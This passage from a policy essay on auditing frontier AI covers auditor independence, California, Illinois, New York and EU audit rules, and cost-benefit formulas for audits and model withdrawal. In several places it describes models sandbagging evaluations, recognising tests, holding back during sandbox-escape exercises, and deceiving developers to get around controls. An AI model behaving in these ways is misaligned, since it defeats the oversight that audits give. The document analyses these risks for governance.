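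Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI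 risks* (2026).

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

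Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to fire someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy may prevent it from defending itself fully. But the researchers can't easily rebut an accusation that OpenAI hasn't spelled out. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four assessors.

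They also worried that colleagues would stop speaking freely. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. That fear could make an audit less informative even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know what they may say tend to say less than they're allowed to. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect legitimate secrets and make it easier to judge a later dismissal.

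### Other ways to pay and protect auditors

An insurer has a reason to want faults found, since it pays for the damage. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars and medical devices, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. This model works well for boilers because a qualified technician can spot the fault. It is harder to apply to frontier AI because an insurer has few past disasters to base prices on, its inspectors may miss a hidden fault, and the worst losses could exceed what it could pay. Insurance looks more promising for ordinary damage, such as an agent deleting customers' files.

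A levy or pooled fund would suit rare and very large harms better. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. She points to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite research that supports her concern, a comparison of one rating agency paid by the companies it rated and another paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

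Paying auditors from a pool doesn't help much if the company still picks the auditor, because it can choose a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random solves this problem, and having a regulator assign them might too. But an auditor who depends on a government for work may be reluctant to embarrass it.

Even if an auditor has a right to publish, a company that dislikes her report can let her publish it and never invite her back. The right is therefore much more useful when someone other than the company decides whether she returns.

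Accreditation alone did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where auditors filed them even though they could lose their certificates. Requiring audits by law won't necessarily make them careful either. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the regulator trusted them so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

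### California's auditor laws

California has started with accreditation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom then issued an executive order directing the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

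On 18 November, Newsom released an 85-page report that the agency had prepared with four outside experts. It aims to make audits accurate risk assessments rather than regulatory theatre (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. The report also recommends extending existing AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

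The recommendation on who chooses the auditor is weaker. According to CalMatters, the group asks California only to consider having state officials assign evaluations, instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors. This proposal is the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Without it, a licensed auditor would still need the approval of the company she examines.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, so companies would still pay their auditors' fees. These recommendations are not law, but legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

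## When is an audit warranted?

Even if the auditor is honest and well paid, an audit is a waste of money if her report wouldn't change what anyone does with the system. If the system has to stop while she works, the audit may cost far more than her fee. Whether an audit is worth having depends on six quantities, which can be combined in a short calculation.

### The gain from an audit

Let p be the chance that a system has a serious defect. Any system that runs brings a benefit B, and a defective one also does harm L. An audit flags a defective system with probability s (its sensitivity) and a sound one with probability f (its false-alarm rate). The audit costs C, which includes the fee, staff time and any delay. Suppose whoever is in charge keeps a flagged system off and lets an unflagged one run.

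If the system would have run anyway, the audit changes the outcome only when it raises a flag. With probability p × s it stops a defective system, which avoids L but gives up B. With probability (1 − p) × f it stops a sound system, which only gives up B. So the audit pays when

p·s·(L − B) > (1 − p)·f·B + C

If the system would otherwise have stayed off, the audit changes the outcome only when it raises no flag. With probability (1 − p)(1 − f) it lets a sound system run and gains B. With probability p(1 − s) it lets a defective one run and gains B − L, which is negative when the harm exceeds the benefit. The condition becomes

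(1 − p)(1 − f)·B + p(1 − s)(B − L) > C

An audit with s equal to f flags sound and defective systems equally often, so its result is no evidence of whether a system is defective. Setting f = s in the first condition reduces the gain before costs to s × (pL − B). This is negative for a sensible operator, who runs an unaudited system only if the expected harm pL is smaller than the benefit B. For a system that would stay off without an audit, the gain is (1 − s)(B − pL), which is also negative, because the reason to keep it off is that pL exceeds B. If pL equals B, the gain is zero. For a sensible operator, such an audit is never worth doing, even if it is free. It would help an operator who was recklessly running a system with pL greater than B, since some of the random flags would switch it off, but switching it off without an audit would help more.

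Real audits can be worse than random, as in the first phase of AISI's sandbagging game.

### A model worth $1 billion a month

The following numbers are illustrative. A model brings $1 billion of benefit in a month, but does $100 billion of harm if it has a serious defect. The chance of a defect is 0.5 percent. An audit catches 40 percent of defects, slightly more than the *AuditBench* agent caught with chat alone, and flags 2 percent of sound models. The expected harm is $500 million, less than the benefit, so without an audit the model would run.

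Stopping defective models is worth 0.005 × 0.4 × $99 billion, or $198 million. False alarms cost 0.995 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or about $20 million. The audit therefore gains about $178 million before subtracting its fee, C, and a fee of $1 million would barely reduce that gain.

Delay matters much more. If the model has to stay off for a week during the audit, the public loses about $230 million of benefit, and the audit is no longer worth it. The break-even point is a little over five days. Even a limited audit takes weeks, so an auditor of a model like this one should start well before the launch date or work while the model runs.

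An audit can benefit society but not the developer. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the harm, because it would go bankrupt or because most victims couldn't sue. For the developer, L is then $10 billion, so stopping defective models is worth $18 million, while false alarms still cost about $20 million. It would lose about $2 million even if the audit were free. Even if nobody there were reckless or dishonest, the company would turn down an audit worth $178 million to society as a whole.

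This is the main economic argument for making audits compulsory, but it depends on the developer keeping a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. If nine tenths of the benefit also went to users, the developer's gain would be about $18 million, and it would willingly pay a $1 million fee.

The next table keeps the original numbers, counts everyone's benefit and harm, and varies only the chance of a defect.

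| Chance of a serious defect | Best choice without an audit | Gain from the audit, before C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Run | −$12 million |
| 0.5% | Run | $178 million |
| 1% | Either | $376 million |
| 1.2% | Stay off | $255 million |
| 2% | Stay off | −$228 million |

A negative figure means that ignoring the auditor's result would be better than acting on it. When the chance of a defect is 0.02 percent, losses from false alarms exceed what the audit saves. At 2 percent, an audit that misses 60 percent of defects shouldn't change the decision, because even a clean result leaves the model too risky to release. A free audit is worth having when the chance is between roughly 0.05 and 1.6 percent, and is worth most at 1 percent, where the decision is closest. An audit is therefore a poor response to a system that already looks very dangerous, unless the auditor can find most of its defects.

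### Numbers nobody agrees on

Nobody has a reliable count of hidden faults in frontier models, so p is largely a matter of judgment. The gain from an audit is $178 million if p is one in 200, but about zero if p is one in 2,000. With p at one in 200, the gain also disappears if L is about $11 billion instead of $100 billion. People who disagree about whether to audit a model may be disagreeing about p or L. An audit can narrow the disagreement over p, which helps with later models, but the formula leaves out this benefit.

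The 2 percent false-alarm rate is also optimistic, because tests with planted faults have included few sound models. In the worked case, even a free audit is no longer worthwhile once the false-alarm rate reaches about 20 percent.

Whether the audit is worthwhile also depends on the timing of the harm. The $230 million cost of turning the model off for a week is based on a single disaster that the pause would only delay. If the harm instead builds up evenly while the model runs, a week off also avoids about $115 million of expected harm, which is enough to make the audit narrowly worthwhile.

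Auditing the model while it runs preserves the benefit of using it, but a defective model can do damage before the audit ends. If the harm builds up evenly, a week-long audit takes up about a quarter of the month in which a flag could help, and the gain falls to about $137 million. That is still better than switching the model off for the week, but leaving it running would be a bad choice if the fault could cause its worst damage in an afternoon. A developer could also remove only the riskiest tools until the audit ends.

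The formula assumes that a flagged system is never run, though often the developer can repair the fault and run the system a few weeks later. An audit that points to a repair is therefore worth more than the formula implies, and a false alarm that a second check corrects does less harm. On the other hand, people may give a system more power after a clean result than they otherwise would, which raises L for any fault the auditor missed.

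### Audits as a deterrent

An audit can also change what a developer does before the auditor arrives. Suppose that a developer would gain g by cutting a corner, such as skipping a safety test. Inspectors check it with probability q, catch the violation with probability s if they check, and can impose a penalty F. The expected penalty is q × s × F, which is at least as large as the gain when

q ≥ g/(s·F)

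If a shortcut saves $2 million, an inspection catches half of such violations, and the penalty is $20 million, inspectors need to check at least one time in five for the expected penalty to match the savings. If the savings are larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance that an inspection catches the violation, even inspecting every time is not enough.

The fines in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires yearly audits from 2028, are small by this measure. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the worked case, launching a week earlier would be worth $23 million to a developer that kept only a tenth of the benefit. If a yearly audit caught 40 percent of the shortcuts that made this possible, the penalty would have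 to be about $58 million to offset that gain. A developer that skips the audit also faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time, which is roughly what a moderate audit costs.

A developer that breaks its published rules may lose customers as well as face a fine, and a government that can suspend the developer's model can threaten a far larger penalty F. The most polluting plants in Gujarat, for example, had reason to fear having their utilities cut off.

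The sensitivity s in this inequality may also be higher than in the worked case, because a skipped test leaves a gap in the records and somebody at the company knows about it. The Illinois act should raise s further, since it forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for handling serious risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the state.

### What should set off an audit

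Regulators can't calculate p and L for every model, so rules rely on signs that are easier to see.

Capability thresholds come closest to matching the condition, because they track how much harm a model could do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Thresholds like these would be good triggers for an audit, since a jump in L can make an audit worthwhile when it wasn't before.

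But someone, usually the developer, has to measure the ability first, and a model that underperforms in tests can stay below the threshold. The Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, but the companies set the thresholds themselves. Setting the audit trigger well below the dangerous level would make measurement errors matter less.

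Training compute is easier to check. Both states' laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a developer can know how many it used before anyone tests the model. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computing. The count includes later rounds of training but not the computing a model uses to answer, which can also improve its results.

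Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a better guide to a company's ability to pay than to the danger of its models. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales could train a model as dangerous as any rival's and would not need an audit in Illinois. In the worked case, the audit fee is tiny compared with the possible harm, so exempting such a company would save little money and risk much greater harm.

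A new release is an obvious time to audit, since nobody has experience with the model and no customers depend on it yet. But a delay hurts the developer most at that point, and an audit at release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. The Illinois General Assembly separately required large developers to send the state a summary of their own assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

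After a release, a change to the system can make an earlier audit out of date, but it is hard to decide which changes matter. Illinois and New York require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The edit to Grok's prompt changed the bot's behaviour within hours without changing the weights, so it might well not have counted as a substantial modification. A rule that covers only changes to the model would also miss a new tool or wider permissions.

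Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for things that change constantly, such as a model's responses and the settings around it, reviews after major events such as a release or serious incident, and periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. This fits the condition well, because a check repeated every day is worthwhile only if each repetition takes very few resources.

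An incident is the strongest trigger because it raises p, the chance of a defect. Suppose that the model in the worked case does something that is ten times as likely from a defective model as from a sound one. The chance of a defect rises from 0.5 percent to about 4.8 percent, and the expected harm rises to $4.8 billion, far above the benefit. The model should then be switched off before it is audited. Switching it back on would require an audit that catches about 80 percent of defects, so one that catches 40 percent wouldn't be enough. An auditor may reach 80 percent after an incident because she knows what she is looking for, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins.

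In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the incident doesn't bring forward the next audit. The definition is also narrow, covering only death or injury after model weights are stolen or control of a model is lost, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition therefore excludes many near misses, even though they reveal faults before anybody is hurt.

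Fixed dates prevent arguments about whether an audit is due. But a company that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, and yearly audits would come late for many models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's procedures change more slowly, so yearly audits suit them better.

Random selection is useful mainly as a deterrent. Inspectors who choose systems at random will mostly examine ones with an ordinary chance of a defect, and many of those audits won't justify their expense. But every developer has to behave as if it might be audited, and the results give an unbiased estimate of p for the systems that nobody examined. Choosing among companies at random makes little sense because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator could instead randomly select models, release decisions or weeks of monitoring records, much as the Gujarat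 researchers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Neither the Illinois act nor the RAISE Act provides for this.

### Illinois and New York

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits of them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

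The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the company to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents its controls. In a signed report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, assesses internal controls, and discloses her methods and conflicts of interest.

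The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require her to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

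An audit under the Illinois act would seldom find a hidden fault in a model, because the act doesn't require anyone to look for one. The auditor checks whether the company does what it promised in its own framework, which none of OpenAI's four embedded assessments covers. The company doesn't have to switch anything off during the audit, and broken promises usually leave traces in records, so the audit could be worthwhile even if it only occasionally prevented a serious lapse. But its usefulness depends on the framework. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't say how strict the company must be about them, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass the audit every year.

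The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic and Accenture run would count as such an interest. These rules do not stop a company from replacing a critical auditor the following year.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the New York State Senate kept only a duty to disclose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the act, a large developer has to describe in its framework how it handles the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and summarise in each transparency report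 how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by reporting that. Customers and journalists could then put pressure on the company, but they wouldn't have an auditor's findings.

A future federal law could replace the Illinois rules, since the act lets developers comply with a designated federal standard instead. To qualify, that standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the act requires.

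### The European Union

The EU relies partly on developers to arrange evaluations and partly on its own powers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The code describes evaluations as integral to the whole life of such a model, so a single test at launch wouldn't be enough.

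Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A company doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. Otherwise, it must give the evaluators adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. This is much closer to white-box access than most outside testers get.

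The exception for comparably safe models fits the condition, because a model that closely resembles a well-tested one should have a lower p. But when a model is opaque, it is hard to show that two versions are alike in the ways that matter. GPT-6 Astra, for example, turned out to be harder to monitor than Sol. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is more worrying. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a company that searches late or offers poor terms is less likely to find one, so the scope of this exception depends heavily on how strictly the EU interprets "reasonable efforts". The European Commission has been consulting experts on the qualifications evaluators will need.

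The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's powers under the act apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from a scientific panel, which suggests that it may sometimes act without one.

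The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also complain that its provider has broken the rules, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes. These companies may notice a change in a model's behaviour early, so their complaints could be a useful warning.

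Asking for documents before testing the model keeps C low when the documents can settle the case. Requiring a suspected risk to be concrete also protects companies from speculative investigations. This requirement is less suitable for a hidden fault, which may become concrete only after somebody has looked inside the model.

The EU can demand much more access than OpenAI has granted its embedded assessors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and any level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it, the Commission can also have the provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's access. Without those logs, a developer would find it harder to learn which tests the evaluators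 ran and prepare the next model for them. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission also picks the outside experts, usually through an open call or from a standing list. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it can't choose the expert itself. This removes much of the conflict of interest that arises when a company decides whether to rehire its auditor.

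However, the AI Act says only that the AI Office "may" evaluate a model and sets no minimum number of evaluations. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how often companies expect the office to use its power. If q is close to zero, even excellent access and a large fine will do little to discourage a shortcut.

### Opacity as a trigger

Opacity affects the condition through p, s and f. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its answers, it is harder to rule out a defect, so p stays higher than it would for a system that engineers can check part by part. A higher p favors an audit. But opacity also makes defects harder to find and harmless oddities harder to dismiss, so s falls and f rises, which makes the audit less useful.

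Opacity alone therefore doesn't justify an audit. A recipe app might run on a neural network nobody can explain, bring its users $1 million of benefit, and have a 1 percent chance of its worst fault, which would cost them $5 million. The same audit as before would save $16,000 on average by stopping defective apps but lose $19,800 through false alarms, so it would lose money even if it were free.

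For the $100 billion model, by contrast, a free audit becomes worthwhile when the chance of a defect reaches about one in 2,000. Nobody can currently show that an opaque frontier model's chance of a defect is lower than that. For a system this powerful, the lack of an explanation of how it works is enough reason to audit, even without any sign of a fault, provided the auditor can work without a long shutdown and raises few false alarms.

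A model with a long record of good service has earned more trust than a new one when it comes to common faults. But that record, like a clean test result, is much weaker evidence against rare or hidden faults.

Whether opacity warrants an audit also depends on its cause. Secrecy can be reason enough. Article 92, for example, allows an evaluation when a provider has supplied insufficient information. If a system is opaque because it is complex, an audit could miss problems, so it is justified only when the possible harm is large enough to make the search worthwhile anyway.

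## How strong must the case be before power is withdrawn, and how much should go?

Audits and incidents can change how likely it seems that a model has a serious defect, but they rarely prove it, so whoever controls the model has to act while still in doubt. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the model is worth and how much harm it could do.

In the worked case, the monthly benefit B is $1 billion and a serious defect does harm L of $100 billion. The expected harm, p × L, equals the benefit when the chance of a defect is

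p = B/L = 1 percent

Above 1 percent, people are better off without the model. A harm of $100 billion is below the bar for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

B should count only what people would lose by going without the model. Often they could go back to the previous model. If that model provides 90 percent of the benefit and has no serious defect, withdrawing the new one costs only $100 million a month, and the threshold for withdrawal drops to 0.1 percent.

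### After a flag or a clean result

If each of 100,000 models like this one has a 0.5 percent chance of a defect, about 500 will be defective. The audit catches 40 percent of defective models and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound ones.

| Audit result | Defective models | Sound models | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 1,990 | 9.1% |
| Not flagged | 300 | 97,510 | 0.3% |

A flagged model should therefore be switched off, even though ten out of eleven flagged models are sound. If eleven of them stay off for a month, the public loses $11 billion of benefit but avoids, on average, about $100 billion of harm. A criminal court would acquit a defendant with a 9 percent chance of being guilty because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake, but leaving a defective model running is a more serious mistake than switching off a sound one.

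The evidence doesn't have to be very strong. Before the audit, the odds of a defect are 1 to 199, and the 1 percent threshold for withdrawing power corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Evidence is enough to cross the threshold if it is slightly more than twice as likely when the model is defective as when it is sound. A flag from this audit is 20 times as likely, because the audit flags 40 percent of defective models and 2 percent of sound ones. If it flagged 20 percent of sound models, a flag would be only twice as likely, and a flagged model would stay just under the threshold.

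A clean result changes the estimate much less, lowering the chance of a defect only from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, because the audit misses most defects. That risk is low enough to keep the model running if the alternative is no model at all, but too high if people could use the older model from the example above.

A developer can't clear a flag by hiring a second auditor of the same quality. Even if the two audits are independent and the second comes back clean, the chance of a defect is still 5.8 percent. The second audit would have to catch about 90 percent of defects for a clean result to bring the chance below 1 percent. It may be easier to find out what set off the flag. If the cause was a harmless oddity, such as the double negatives that skewed AISI's probe results, the flag is much weaker evidence of a defect.

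All of this depends on a starting value for p. People disagree about what could show that p is low when nobody can explain how the model works.

### Trusting a proven record

The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine in 2019, argued that careful testing matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but trials later showed that this was false. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed whose illnesses that system would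 have detected.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma made the related argument in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if the process behind it is reliable. People can judge this from validation tests, robustness checks, the algorithm's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. But Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability alone settles what a doctor should do for a patient. A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

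Drugs suit this view well because a drug's chemical formula stays the same and the drug can't act differently because it is being tested. A new frontier model has no record, and its developer may replace it before it acquires much of one. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on the record would need 300 months, or 25 years, without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the monthly chance of one is below 1 percent. Less than three months separated Sol from Astra. Records from several models could be pooled, but only if the models are alike in relevant ways. The record also comes partly from situations in which the model may have thought it was being watched.

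London's position is stricter than it first appears, because he wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as a drug has a list of approved uses. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, so his rule would at first prohibit most of its uses, then allow them one at a time as tests supported them.

### Requiring models that people can read

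Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read. She objected to the common practice of using a second program to explain a black box. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases, with nobody knowing in advance which ones.

She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin pointed to a rule a few lines long that predicts about as well using only age, sex and the number of past offences. She suggested that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

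A hospital example supports her case. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight it gave to asthma. London answered that the network was right about patients who receive normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. His answer works when people know which decision they are testing for, but a readable model also helps when they have overlooked something.

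Of the positions here, Rudin's is best suited to a system that is new, changes often, or might behave differently under observation. People can read a short rule before it is used and again after every change, and it gives the same answer whether or not anyone is watching. But nobody has an interpretable model that can do what a frontier model does. OpenAI's sparse models, in which researchers could trace a circuit for closing quotation marks, are far smaller and less capable.

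Her rule therefore allows general-purpose frontier models but excludes them from decisions that a simpler model can make equally well. The bank in the loan example could use a scorecard that gives points for income and past repayments, and the applicant could then see whether her postcode was on it. A stricter rule that banned opaque systems from all high-stakes work, however well they performed, would give up the full $1 billion a month in the worked case. That makes sense only if the chance of a defect is above 1 percent.

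### Making the developer argue for safety

A third view is that a system should get power only after its developer has argued that this would be safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer must write down its reasons so that others can challenge them, but it doesn't have to explain the system fully. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it.

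Shifting the burden of proof mainly changes who loses when evidence is thin. Suppose the best available estimates put p between 0.05 and 5 percent, and nobody can narrow the range. Neither side can then prove its case, so the model runs if critics have to prove that it is too dangerous, and stays off if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

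Opacity affects these arguments differently. An argument from inability fails if the model underperformed in tests, as AISI's sandbagging models did. Arguments from trustworthiness are weakened most when a model recognises that it is being tested. Arguments from control need the least insight into the model, since engineers can test a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) by attacking it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company does this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. But if those models hold back during the exercise, the sandbox will look stronger than it is.

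During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. As a model gains access to more people and tools, alignment and the controls built into the system around the model matter more. Therefore, as the model becomes more powerful, the developer has to rely more on the model's good intentions, which are among the hardest things to demonstrate.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It said developers probably could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

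The guidelines are fairly concrete. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- check training data with both AI agents and people, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests
- hide the chain of thought from automated graders
- track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can later edit
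- monitor training live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically

The item on recognising tests is especially useful because it makes weak evidence a reason to stop. If a model appears to recognise when it is being tested, its developer would have to deal with that problem before citing its good test results. But the guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

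A safety case works for a new system because it doesn't depend on a track record, but it works less well when conditions change. An argument about a model with no internet connection no longer holds once somebody connects the model, so the developer has to keep revising the case or restrict the system to the conditions the case covers.

The case also depends on its premises. Apollo is testing four claims at OpenAI about whether models subvert their controls, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its outside assessments complement its safety cases. If a case needed all four claims to be true, and each was independently 99 percent certain, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. A false premise doesn't mean the model is defective, but if one in four models with such a flawed case had a serious defect, that alone would put p at about 1 percent.

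The developer of a new and powerful system should bear the burden of proof, because it knows the most about the system and can delay giving it power. A good record can then justify more power over time, as London would want. Under either approach, someone still has to decide what the system may do while the argument is incomplete.

### Removing part of the power

Developers can usually restrict a system partially instead of letting it run freely or shutting it down. Suppose a restriction on the $1 billion model reduces its benefit by 5 percent, or $50 million a month, and its expected harm by 80 percent. After a clean audit, the expected harm is about $307 million, so the restriction avoids about $245 million of it, for a net gain of about $195 million a month. Restricting the model can therefore be worthwhile even after a good audit result.

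In general, a restriction that gives up a share b of the benefit and removes a share r of the harm is worthwhile when

p > (b × B)/(r × L)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.0625 percent, or one in 1,600. Few people could claim to know that an opaque frontier model poses a risk below that.

The same restriction makes a shutdown harder to justify. The restricted model still brings $950 million of benefit and does only a fifth of the expected harm, so shutting it down is better only when p is above 4.75 percent. A flagged model, at 9.1 percent, should still be shut down. The incident considered earlier, which was ten times as likely from a defective model, raised p to 4.8 percent, almost exactly the new threshold, so a strict restriction would be about as good as a shutdown. The restriction also makes it easier to bring back a flagged model. A second audit would have to catch only a little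 over half of defects, instead of 90 percent, for a clean result to justify running the model in restricted form.

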